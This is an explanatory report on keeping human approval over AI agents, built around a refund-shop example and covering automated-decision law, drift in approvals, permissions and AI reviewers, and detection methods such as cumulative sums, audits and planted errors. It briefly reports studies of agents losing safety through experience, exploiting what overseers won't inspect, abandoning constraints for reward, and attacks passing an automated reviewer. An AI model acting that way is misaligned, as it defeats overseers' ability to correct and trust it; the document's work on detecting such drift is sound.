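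Adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. The ICO, summarising its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, says reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must have the authority and competence to go against it, and must weigh all the available input data and other factors. Fraud findings closed within seconds, as in Michigan, would almost certainly not meet these requirements.

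The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened this rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. Companies may now let software alone make most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and allow them to give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

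In many cases, this change moves the guaranteed human role from before the decision to after it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls a person's part in making the decision "human involvement" and a later review on request "human intervention". Intervention comes too late to prevent the initial harm, and it helps only people who ask for it.

A decision stays outside the new rules only if human involvement in it is meaningful. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, this depends on whether someone can really influence the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* refers to involvement "in the taking of the decision", so a manager who only approved the general rule has probably not been involved in each case. The Act's test for intelligence services is weaker and requires only that a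 person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. Ministers can also define meaningful involvement for particular cases by regulation. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026.

California's new law covers decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output, and the employer may not use any output for the decision that the person can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This is close to the arrangement in which a reviewer can only stop an adverse decision.

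The corroboration can be weak, however, because the reviewer may rely only on the data behind the system's output, without using manager evaluations or witness interviews. Suppose software recommends dismissing a driver for late deliveries. A reviewer who checks only the delivery times would confirm the lateness without learning that the company's van kept breaking down.

Employees also find out late, because the new law doesn't require notice until the employer announces the decision. An earlier version of the bill would have required notice before employers used such systems. Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) reports that the governor called this requirement overly burdensome when he vetoed that version. The new law sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

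In a non-binding framework, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends that companies have people approve sensitive actions before AI agents carry them out. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule the agents and how quickly they respond.

These laws mainly protect people affected by individual decisions, though they have separate rules on changing an approved system. None of the provisions described here expressly requires a person's approval for an agent to raise its own limit. The refund shop would have to adopt that rule itself.

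### The refund agent's list

The shop could divide its decisions like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund under $20, within policy and the daily total, to the original card | Agent | The loss is small and capped |
| Standard message about a refund | Agent | It is irreversible but trivial |
| Refusal of a claim under $20 | Agent, reported the same day; the customer can ask for a clerk | The effect is small and a clerk can correct it |
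| Lower limit or additional check | Agent, reported to the manager at once | It reduces what the agent can do alone |
| Refund of $20 or more | Clerk | The agent's record is still too short |
| Claim that a product injured someone | Clerk, whatever the amount | More than the refund is at stake |
| Fraud accusation or account closure | Clerk, using evidence beyond the agent's score | It affects the customer's reputation and access |
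| Reasonable claim that the policy excludes | Manager | The shop has to choose between its aims |
| Higher limit, less logging or a shorter list of reserved decisions | Manager | It changes what people will see later |

The $20 limit follows from the earlier cost assumptions. A record of 100 correct refunds was too short to stop asking a clerk about $35 refunds, but it is long enough for refunds under $20, where a minute of the clerk's time is worth spending only if more than about 4% are bad. About 180 correct refunds would justify a $50 limit, provided somebody has checked that they were correct and not merely approved.

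A daily cap on refunds limits how much the shop can lose through many small mistakes. Ninety refunds averaging $10 cost $900, so a cap of $1,200 leaves some room on a busy day. If the agent started wrongly paying $19 to everyone who asked, the cap would stop it after 63 payments. The daily report should group refunds and refusals by product so that the manager can spot a batch of faulty kettles.

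The clerk would still decide 110 refunds a day. If the 100 refunds between $20 and $100 took a minute each, 100 minutes of the original workload would remain for the ten largest, or ten minutes each. Fraud accusations should stay with the clerk even if the clerk rarely disagrees with the agent. Pan argues that a checkpoint may remain necessary for accountability when people rarely intervene.

If a customer with three orders writes "refund my order", the agent should ask which one. When no clerk is available, claims reserved for a clerk wait until morning. But if a claim involves a possible injury, the agent should immediately send a prepared warning to stop using the product, and the clerk decides on the claim later.

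Only the manager can loosen the list, and the software should store it where the agent can't edit it. The agent may recommend a higher limit and supply the evidence. A clerk with speed targets shouldn't approve the increase, because it would make those targets easier to meet. The manager also has a conflict of interest, because the shop saves money by rejecting claims. Someone outside the refund team should therefore also approve any change that lets software accuse customers of fraud.

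## How automated adjustments drift

If only the manager can raise the refund limit, the agent can't loosen its own oversight in one step. But the system she approved can still turn into a different one, through changes that nobody brought to her or through a series of requests that each looked reasonable. This is drift, a gradual departure of a system's behaviour, or of its review, from what people originally checked and accepted. It can start in six places:

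| What changes | In the refund shop | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | A new supplier's kettles fail in a new way, and some customers start sharing a forged receipt | The agent, its rules and its limit |
| The right answer to the same case | The shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, but the agent still refuses a claim on day 40 | The claims and the agent |
| Thresholds | The limit rises from $20 to $50, then to $100 | The rule for raising it |
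| Permissions | The agent gains access to vouchers for a sale and to addresses for a product recall, and keeps both | Each permission, as somebody granted it |
| The automated reviewer | After a model update, it starts passing claims that have no photograph | The reviewer's instructions |
| Human standards | The clerk stops opening the photographs | The clerk's formal duties |

Elkhatib and Elhabbash separate changes in a system's surroundings from changes in the system itself. New kinds of claim and a new returns policy are changes in the surroundings, so an agent can drift away from what the shop needs even if the agent stays the same.

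Telling the agent about a new policy may not be enough. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes agents that act on an outdated fact or rule even though the text they are given includes the update. An AI judge identified these failures, and people who checked its labels attributed fewer failures to this cause, so the reported rates are upper limits. Memory can also lose the conditions attached to a rule. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes some drift to repeated summarising, which discards detail. "Refund a faulty kettle if the photograph shows the fault" could become "refund faulty kettles", and then "refund kettles".

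### A limit that only rises

In its original form, the refund agent raised its own limit after 100 approvals in a row. That sounds strict, but the agent can keep trying until it gets a lucky run. If the clerk approves each claim with probability $a$, independently of the others, the expected number of claims before $n$ approvals in a row is

$$E = \frac{a^{-n} - 1}{1 - a}$$

Suppose 5% of the 70 daily claims between $20 and $50 are bad, and the clerk never refuses a good one:

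| Share of bad claims the clerk catches | Claims approved | Average time until the limit rises |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 48 days |
| 60% | 97% | 10 days |
| 13.6% | 99.3% | 2 days |

Anthropic measured the last catch rate with paid testers, and nobody has measured it for refund clerks. But even a perfect clerk only delays the increase, because the rule counts the good run and ignores the refusals before it. Requiring the manager's approval fixes this only if she sees those refusals too.

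### Learning from careless approvals

A rule based on the overall approval rate does count refusals, but it depends even more on how carefully people review. If a share $b$ of some class of actions is bad and people catch a share $d$ of the bad ones, the approval rate is

$$a = 1 - b\,d$$

If half the actions in a class were bad, reviewers who caught every bad action would approve 50% of the class. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the bad actions would approve about 93%, enough to trigger a rule that relaxes checks at 90% approval. At the 5% catch rate that testers showed late in a session, reviewers would approve 95% of a class in which every action was bad.

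This illustration combines two unrelated sources, Anthropic's catch rates and the 90% rule from Hedwig, which Shukla and colleagues built. Nobody has tested Hedwig with users this inattentive. The calculation also assumes that people approve every harmless action. If they refused more than about 6% of harmless actions, the approval rate would fall below 90% and the class would fail the test.

Hedwig's learned score has the same weakness. It would settle near 0.93 if it were trained on enough of these decisions and could recognise the class, which would put it above the 0.90 threshold at which actions proceed unflagged.

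Hedwig's hard constraints, revocable trust and minimum number of check-ins limit the damage. Even past the 90% mark, Hedwig can skip its plan check only for low-risk plans, and security-sensitive files still trigger the check. Hedwig records how carefully a developer reviews changes, but the 90% rule counts only approvals. Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight to keep up with changing preferences. That would also make the software respond faster to a developer who has stopped reading.

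In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behavior, and some of the change may be sensible, since 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. But others were tired or rushing to meet a deadline, and their approvals look the same in a log. The researchers therefore warn designers not to treat repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants software to make the same decision in future.

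Training an agent on approvals from tired users can also teach it to seek quick approvals. Mitchell and colleagues add that if an agent could predict what its overseer won't inspect, it could confine its failures to those areas. They don't measure how often either happens.

### Permissions that accumulate

In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had a standing rule allowing shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At that pace every user would have a standing rule within a year, so the growth has to slow. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice.

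The figure counts users with at least one rule, so it doesn't show how many rules each person has or how often people delete them. But rules can stay in place after the reason for them is gone. Auto mode suspends only the broadest ones, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A developer might leave auto mode to handle something sensitive personally, and find that a forgotten Python rule lets the agent run commands without a prompt.

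*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined do, but this helps only if users go back and review those permissions.

Some proposals would make permissions accumulate automatically. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests giving agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks based on evidence such as a reputation score above a trusted threshold. If that score counts users' approvals, careless approvals will raise it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes software that predicts whether a user would grant a request, with 94.4% accuracy on its high-confidence predictions. But the same paper found that people grant agents more access than the agents need, and software that accurately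 copies those choices will also grant too much access.

### Mistakes that nobody labels

While the clerk reviews every refund, each decision gives the agent feedback to learn from, though it is unreliable. Once the limit reaches $50, most refunds go through without that feedback. Researchers call a related problem selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. For example, an employer sees a candidate's job performance only after hiring that candidate (*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, 2020). *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites evidence that testing credit-scoring software only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy for all applicants.

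An agent's action goes ahead without anyone judging it. People still report some mistakes, but they report some kinds more than others. A customer wrongly refused $35 will probably complain, while one wrongly paid $35 has good reason to keep quiet. If the agent learns from complaints, nearly every correction will push it towards paying.

Retraining only on the outcomes that can still be observed can reinforce the error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model receives outcome data only for the cases it accepts, and all of those cases turn out well. The best fit to this data is always the most extreme setting the designers allow, because the data contains no evidence against accepting.

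De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard statistical corrections for biased samples also often fail, even when the data include every factor that influenced the earlier decisions. These corrections commonly give extra weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones. If software approves every refund under $50, the shop has no recently reviewed cases of that size to weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some gaps using decisions on which experts are consistent. That may work when the experts are careful, but consistency doesn't show that they are, since a clerk who approves everything is also consistent.

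### When the automated reviewer changes

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but its verdicts can change when its provider replaces the model behind it. The clearest measurements of this come from other kinds of judging. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 AI models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 random papers, the share that Claude Opus rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 5.5. Two versions of Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. In both comparisons, no paper went from unacceptable to acceptable. When Guo ran the same version twice on about two dozen papers, at most five verdicts changed, so chance doesn't explain the shift.

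The two Opus versions still largely agreed about which papers were better. Their rankings of another 57 papers had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. An updated refund reviewer might likewise agree with its predecessor about which claims look most suspicious but refuse far more or far fewer of them. Instructions may not keep the standard steady either. When Guo told both Opus versions that about 30% of submissions get in, the shares they accepted differed by 79 points on a smaller set of papers.

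Updating an AI reviewer can make it stricter or more lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that score essays. All five changed how severely the models marked, but not in a consistent direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing one version of Mistral-Small with the next changed the set of proposals in the top 30% by 59%, even though the prompts and threshold stayed the same.

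None of those models was approving an agent's actions, but Anthropic has reported a smaller change in a model that does. After Apollo Research, a safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings. On a new set of attacks, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. This was a clear improvement overall, but a customer could still lose a protection it relied on without changing anything itself.

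A company that uses one model to judge another may also misidentify which one changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that an unannounced update to the judge can look exactly like a decline in the system it judges.

### Agents that learn from experience

Harmless experience can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents on seven models, let them gather experience from harmless tasks only, and then gave them harmful ones. The models stayed fixed, but the agents could look up three notes from earlier work at each step. In one browser test, the share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose from 17% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% with GPT-4o. The share rose for every model on all three sets of tests.

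To check whether longer prompts were responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with ordinary instructions of the same length. In the browser test, the rates were then 17% for Claude and 38% for GPT-4o, almost the same as the starting rates. The content of the notes therefore caused most of the increase, probably because it described how to finish tasks but not when to refuse them.

The agents became less safe partly because they became more competent. In household tests, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the notes helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously helped keep those agents safe. No model returned to its original level of safety as experience accumulated, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also made the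 agents refuse harmless requests.

Shao and colleagues found a larger effect in a coding agent. After three rounds of drawing lessons from ordinary programming problems, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%. In another experiment, software rearranged an agent's workflow to improve its coding, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow, which looked innocuous, produced three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

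When Shao and colleagues had models retrain themselves, safety declined steadily, but their simulated refund agent changed abruptly after one bad refund received a high rating. Someone watching for a slow trend could miss a change like that.

Newer models resist some kinds of drift better. *Technical Report* (2025) tested whether agents keep to their assigned goals over more than 100,000 tokens (units of text). Every agent tended to drift more in long tasks that required adaptation under pressure to abandon the goal. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents mostly kept to their goal in simulated stock trading, even under such pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. Upgrading the refund agent's model while keeping its memory might therefore preserve the old fault.

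Restoring an old setting may not help either. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a preliminary run in which an agent accumulated 50 memories while working under an altered description of itself. Restoring the original description left the agent's behaviour almost as far from its starting point as before. The memories may have preserved the change, or they may have shifted the topics the agent wrote about, and one run isn't enough to tell which. If the memories preserved the change, putting the refund limit back to $20 wouldn't make the agent behave as it did when the manager approved it.

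*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that agents abandoned their initial constraints when they repeatedly earned high rewards for breaking them, and that this behaviour could spread between agents. Like most of these experiments, it used a test environment that researchers designed to expose the problem. The experiments are good evidence that learning can make agents less safe, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

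### Drift and wanted change

An adaptive system is supposed to change. A refund agent should pay more refunds if a new supplier's kettles keep breaking, but not if claims rise because customers are sharing a forged receipt. Adaptation is desirable when it serves the aims of the people responsible for the system, given the facts and current policies. Drift is harmful when it moves the system away from those aims without those people's agreement.

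A rising approval rate doesn't show whether the agent has improved or the clerk reviewing its proposals is catching fewer bad ones. Suppose 20% of the proposals are bad and the clerk catches half of those, so the clerk approves 90% of all proposals. A few months later, the clerk approves 97%. The agent may have improved until only 6% of its proposals are bad, with the clerk still catching half of them. Or 20% may still be bad, with the clerk now catching only 15% of those. A rule that relaxes checks as approvals rise would relax them in either case.

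The approval rate also depends on which cases the agent brings to the clerk. If the agent stops asking about refunds it judges easy, including those it misjudges, the rate will reflect only the refunds it still asks about.

Even a perfectly attentive clerk couldn't settle every case. When the shop decides to be generous in December, someone with authority has changed the right answers. Elkhatib and Elhabbash observe that designers of learning systems tend to favour what is easy to measure, such as performance, and leave out matters such as ethics and equality. The approval rate is easy to measure, but no one can tell from it whether the agent became more generous because the manager asked it to or because generosity earned it good ratings.

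## How to detect drift and when to restore human approval

The refund shop's manager can recognise drift only by comparing the agent with a fixed baseline. She needs a dated record of the behaviour she accepted, stored where the agent can't edit it. Last week's figures are a poor baseline because an agent that changes a little every week will always look similar to the week before. The record might include the model version, a copy of the agent's memory and permissions, the share of refunds that go through without approval, the refusal rate for each kind of claim, and the agent's answers to some stored test claims.

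Suppose the limit is $50, so 160 of the 200 daily refunds, or 80%, go through without the clerk's approval. The agent then learns that partial refunds of $49 go through immediately, and starts offering them on larger claims. The share of refunds paid without approval rises by half a percentage point a week. An alarm set to go off when the share rises by two points in a week never does, and after 40 weeks the clerk sees no refunds.

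Real figures also vary by chance. With 1,400 refunds a week, the share would typically move about a point either way, so the weekly alarm would go off about once in six weeks during the drift and once in 11 weeks with no drift, which is too small a difference to be useful.

Comparing longer periods can also miss slow decline. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the US retailer Target, where an AI model scores samples of product recommendations every four hours. To catch slow decline, the software compares the last seven days with the last 30 and warns when the share of poor recommendations is ten percentage points higher in the shorter period. Both periods move forward every day, so during a steady rise their averages differ by only about 11.5 days' worth of change. The software therefore warns only if the share rises by roughly six points a week. At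 half a point a week, the share would grow by 26 points in a year without triggering a warning.

Checking each action against fixed rules can miss gradual drift. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) simulated an agent whose use of low-risk tools fell gradually from 75% of its actions to 15%. A check for forbidden actions never fired, because every action was allowed. A second detector compared the agent with a rolling record of its own behaviour. Its score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 by the end of the run as the drifted behaviour became part of the record. A score measured against a frozen record rose to 0.217, but took about 200 steps to cross its alarm threshold. The two scores combine different measurements, and the rolling score still ended higher in two of the three scenarios. The simulation supports the claim that a rolling record comes to treat drifted behaviour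 as normal, but it doesn't show that a frozen record triggers an alarm sooner.

### A cumulative sum

Factories have long used a test called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to catch small changes that last. Let $x_t$ be this week's figure and $b$ the baseline. Choose an allowance $k$, the amount of change to ignore each week, and a threshold $h$. Then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - b - k)$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds $h$. Excesses add up from week to week, while weeks near or below the baseline bring the sum back towards zero. With a baseline of 80%, $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, all in percentage points, the shop's figures would run like this:

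| Week | Share without approval | Added this week | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 81.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 81.5% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 82.0% | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 82.5% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 83.0% | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The sum reaches the threshold in week five and passes it in week six, at 83%. By then about 147 more refunds have been handled without the clerk than would have been at the baseline rate.

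A plain alarm at 83% would have worked as well here. The cumulative sum is better at catching a small, lasting rise in the share. If the share jumped to 81.5% and stayed there, it would never set off the plain alarm, but it would add a point to the sum every week and raise the alarm in week six. A rise of half a point or less adds nothing, however long it lasts, so the manager's choice of $k$ determines how much permanent change she is willing to miss.

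A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, recommends setting $k$ at half the shift the user wants to detect quickly. It measures shifts, $k$ and $h$ in standard deviations, the usual size of chance variation. With $k$ at half a standard deviation and $h$ at five, the cumulative sum test takes 10.4 observations on average to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, compared with 43.9 for a conventional chart, which judges each observation by itself. With no shift, the cumulative sum test gives a false alarm once in 465 observations on average. The conventional chart detects very large jumps slightly faster, so factories often run both.

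The shop's settings are close to the textbook's, because one standard deviation of its weekly share is about 1.1 points. Since the shop watches only for increases, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm every ten years. That estimate assumes refunds are independent, which is optimistic when a faulty batch of kettles can produce 50 claims. If holidays and recalls raised that standard deviation to two points, false alarms would come about twice a year.

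An unsteady signal can make the drift test useless. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) applied the test to the errors of a model that predicts its surroundings. These errors never settled, even without drift, and the paper reports a false-alarm rate above 95%.

Settings also carry over badly from one AI model to another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers developed a cumulative-sum rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It caught six of 18 drifting conversations in the first and one of 18 in the second. The shop would have to recalibrate its alarms whenever the agent's model changed. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests running the same scenarios repeatedly to measure how much a system's behaviour varies when nothing is wrong.

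The unapproved share is easy to monitor because software can count it. The error rate would be more informative, but someone has to find the errors first. The system can also change while the figure stays steady. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of a lending agent that keeps approving 73% of applications while its reasons for approving them shift. Keeping a separate sum for each product and type of claim would reveal some of these changes, but it would also cause more false alarms.

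### A window that adjusts itself

To use the cumulative sum, the manager must know what is normal and how large a change matters. In *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) proposed a test called ADWIN for data streams whose rate of change nobody can predict.

ADWIN keeps a window of recent observations, which grows while the data look stable. After each new observation, it tries splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ observations and a newer part with $n_1$. In its simplest form, for observations between 0 and 1, it declares a change if the two averages differ by at least

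$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{1/n_0 + 1/n_1}$$

where $n = n_0 + n_1$ and a smaller $\delta$ means fewer false alarms. It then drops the older part and carries on. Long windows let ADWIN detect small differences, and short ones let it recover quickly after a sudden change.

After a stable year at 80%, with $\delta = 0.05$, this version would detect the shop's half-point weekly rise in about week ten, four weeks later than the cumulative sum. It would then discard the old data and treat the higher share as normal. The manager would learn that something had changed, but not how far the agent had moved from what she accepted.

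That makes ADWIN a better choice for things nobody approved, such as the mix of claims customers send in. Kettle claims may double after a sale, and the shop needs to know that without treating last spring's level as correct. A fixed baseline suits the agent's limits, refusals and unapproved share, because somebody accepted particular values for them.

Adaptive agents complicate this division. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that fixed baselines may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or their inputs keep changing. If the manager approves a more generous policy, comparisons with the old baseline will trigger alarms about a change she wanted. She can record a new baseline when she approves the change, but she should keep the old ones to measure the total change over time. Otherwise, twenty approved one-point changes in the same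 direction would move the agent 20 points from where it started, and no comparison would show more than a one-point change.

A company should try any drift test on simulated drift before relying on it. In the conversation experiments, the researchers' ADWIN monitor never raised an alarm because their code left out part of the formula. Correcting the code didn't change their conclusions, but a company with the same bug might have taken the lack of alarms as evidence that there was no drift.

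### Auditing what nobody approved

Charts of shares and averages can't show whether a particular refund was right. For that, somebody has to look at refunds that went through without review, and the choice must be random and outside the agent's control. If a share $r$ of these refunds is bad and an auditor recognises a share $d$ of the bad ones, the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

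$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - r\,d)}$$

For one bad refund in 1,000, the catch rate makes an enormous difference:

| Auditor's catch rate | Reviews needed | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 60% | About 5,000 | 83 hours |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's paid testers) | About 22,000 | 367 hours |

At 160 unapproved refunds a day, the shop would need more than four months to accumulate 22,000. A careful auditor could spend seven minutes on each case and still finish 3,000 in less time than the inattentive one needs for 22,000. The shop should therefore pay for a few auditors who have enough time and evidence and can telephone customers, instead of asking many people to skim. Even the 22,000 figure assumes that the auditor misses bad refunds at random. An auditor who can't recognise a forged receipt will miss it however many cases they review.

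An audit that finds nothing is also easy to misread. After 3,000 careful reviews without a bad refund, the shop can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 are bad. But if the auditors caught only 13.6% of bad refunds, the true rate could be as high as about seven in 1,000 with the same audit result.

Finding one bad refund doesn't reveal drift, since bad refunds may have been just as common last year. Auditors would need roughly 9,000 careful reviews to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of two in 1,000 from a baseline of one in 1,000. Audits will therefore detect a rise in common mistakes much sooner than a rise in rare, serious ones.

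Auditors can improve their chances by reviewing more of the refunds that matter, such as those just under the limit, as long as they correct for this when they estimate the overall rate. Target's monitor samples popular products more often, and Nesen and colleagues warn that its averages therefore don't describe the whole catalogue. Software can also pick out suspicious cases. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which safety improved when a weaker, trusted model and a limited number of human audits oversaw a stronger, untrusted model. But some of the sample has to stay random so that auditors can also find mistakes the software doesn't flag.

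### Test claims, held-back claims and planted errors

A quicker check is to give the agent the same stored claims after every change and compare its answers. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two successive versions choose a different outcome:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as pay, refuse or ask a person. A difference between versions may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies cases that somebody should inspect. If both versions pay the customer but the new one pays the wrong amount, the measure stays at zero.

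Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual drift, just as comparing with last week can. Ten updates that each change 2% of the outcomes could together change as many as 20%, so the shop should also compare every version with the one the manager accepted. It should test the agent with its current memory and permissions, because a clean copy could pass even if the agent in use had learned to pay everybody. It should repeat the test on a schedule, since a provider can replace a model without telling its customers. For that reason, Nesen and colleagues recommend periodically having Target's AI judge rescore a fixed set of products.

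Stored claims can't represent a kind of fraud that appeared last month. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that did equally well on ordinary test data behaved differently under conditions closer to real use. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of unusual cases each time, but the results on those cases can be compared directly with the accepted version's results only if that version can still run on them.

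Another method is to keep a random share of routine refunds under human approval. If the software held back 5% of the 160, the clerk would decide eight a day, preferably before seeing the agent's proposal. Those decisions would supply the feedback that disappears when software approves everything, and the clerk would keep some practice. About 240 cases a month are enough to notice bad claims rising from 5% to 10%, but far too few to reliably detect a problem that affects one refund in 1,000, which would appear in the sample about once every four months. The method also makes eight customers a day wait for reasons unrelated to their claims.

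The clerk may have stopped reading, and neither stored nor held-back claims would reveal this. To measure attention, the shop can plant known errors, such as a duplicate claim with an altered date, and block payment on any the clerk approves. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it.

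The best support for doing so comes from a laboratory study, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), in which volunteers looked for weapons in simulated baggage X-rays. People usually miss many rare targets, but the volunteers missed fewer after a short burst of practice in which weapons were common and they learned at once whether they were right. They then stayed more willing to report a weapon while weapons were rare and they got no feedback. This suggests giving the clerk an occasional concentrated session of planted errors as well as scattering a few through the day. However, the volunteers were looking for objects in pictures, and Becker and colleagues found that practice with planted targets mostly helps people find similar ones.

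Planted errors also help show whether the approval rate is rising because the agent has improved or because the clerk has become less careful. A clerk who still catches half of 40 planted errors would find about 20, while one who now catches 15% would find about six. Even 40 planted errors give only a rough estimate, since a clerk who catches 24 could have a true catch rate anywhere from 45% to 74%.

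Review times and refusal rates are easier to collect because the software already records them. Mitchell and colleagues would watch for falling review times, but these can have innocent causes. A clerk may speed up because the agent now displays the photograph beside the claim. Long review times can also mislead, since a clerk who leaves a case open during a break appears thorough. A change in these figures is a good reason to plant some errors and see whether clerks catch them, but it is weak grounds for disciplining anyone.

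### After an alarm

The shop should first freeze the agent's adjustments. The agent keeps working, but it can't raise its limit, write new lessons to memory or gain permissions until somebody has investigated. The freeze has little downside and stops the problem growing, so even a weak sign of drift justifies it.

When an agent drifts, the software around it has to change what the agent can do, because telling the agent that it has drifted is not enough. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) tested such a warning on six commercial models by adding it to 20 prompts that invited unsafe behaviour. The effect was modest and depended on the kind of behaviour.

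If the investigation confirms the drift, or can't rule it out quickly, the shop should return to the last accepted version. It should restore the model, memory, rules and permissions together, because an agent with its old settings but new memories may keep behaving the way that triggered the alarm. The shop should keep a copy of the drifted version for the investigation, then run the stored claims through the restored version to check that it behaves as it did when the manager accepted it.

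Sometimes a smaller repair is possible. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses a cumulative-sum test to retire individual learned rules, and notes that earlier analyses of self-modifying agents never remove a rule once it is adopted. If the shop could trace the drift to a rule about $49 offers, it could delete that rule and keep the rest.

A full return may also be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model or the systems around it have changed. Zhu and Cai found that published evidence on recovery lags behind evidence of what agents can do, and that researchers often test recovery only where they can reset everything. A company that has never rehearsed restoring its agent shouldn't assume it can.

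Meanwhile, a person should approve the affected class of actions again. In the shop, that might be partial refunds between $40 and $50, perhaps 30 a day. Sending all 160 back to the clerk would multiply the queue by five and make each review less careful. If the shop can't tell which refunds are affected, it can hold the less urgent ones until the clerk has time to read them.

Restoring approval protects customers only if the reviewer catches mistakes. Li and colleagues calculate the risk for a task of 100 steps, each at least 95% reliable, with a check every 13 steps. If a check corrects a mistake 99% of the time, the chance that at least one of the eight checks leaves a mistake uncorrected is at most 3.8%. At a correction rate of 13.6%, the same formula gives a ceiling of almost 99%, which offers no assurance. If the clerk's inattention caused the drift, the shop needs a different reviewer,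 or fewer cases per reviewer, before it restores approval.

A person should also decide when to lift the restriction. Four weeks without a problem would not justify lifting it automatically, because the agent was supervised throughout and had no chance to repeat the problem. Before deciding, the manager should see what caused the drift, what has changed since, and how the agent performed on the stored claims.

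After the restriction ends, the shop can make its alarm more sensitive for a while by starting the cumulative sum at half the threshold instead of zero. With the earlier settings, the same half-point weekly rise would trigger an alarm in week four, at 82%. On the textbook's chart, this head start cuts the average number of observations needed to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35. False alarms become only slightly more common, going from one in 465 observations to one in 430.

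### False alarms

If a false alarm sends 30 refunds a day back to the clerk for a week, the clerk does 210 more minutes of work, which costs about $105 at the rate used earlier, and 210 customers have to wait. That is trivial once in ten years, but a shop that ran 20 charts, each with a false alarm every ten years, would average two such weeks a year.

A simpler test can catch more drift than the cumulative sum and still be much worse, because it raises too many false alarms. In the conversation experiments, a plain threshold rule flagged 11 of 18 drifting conversations in one model and 16 of 18 in the other, but it also flagged six and three, respectively, of the 12 conversations without drift. Staff who investigate that many false alarms will start to dismiss them, just as developers click through approval prompts.

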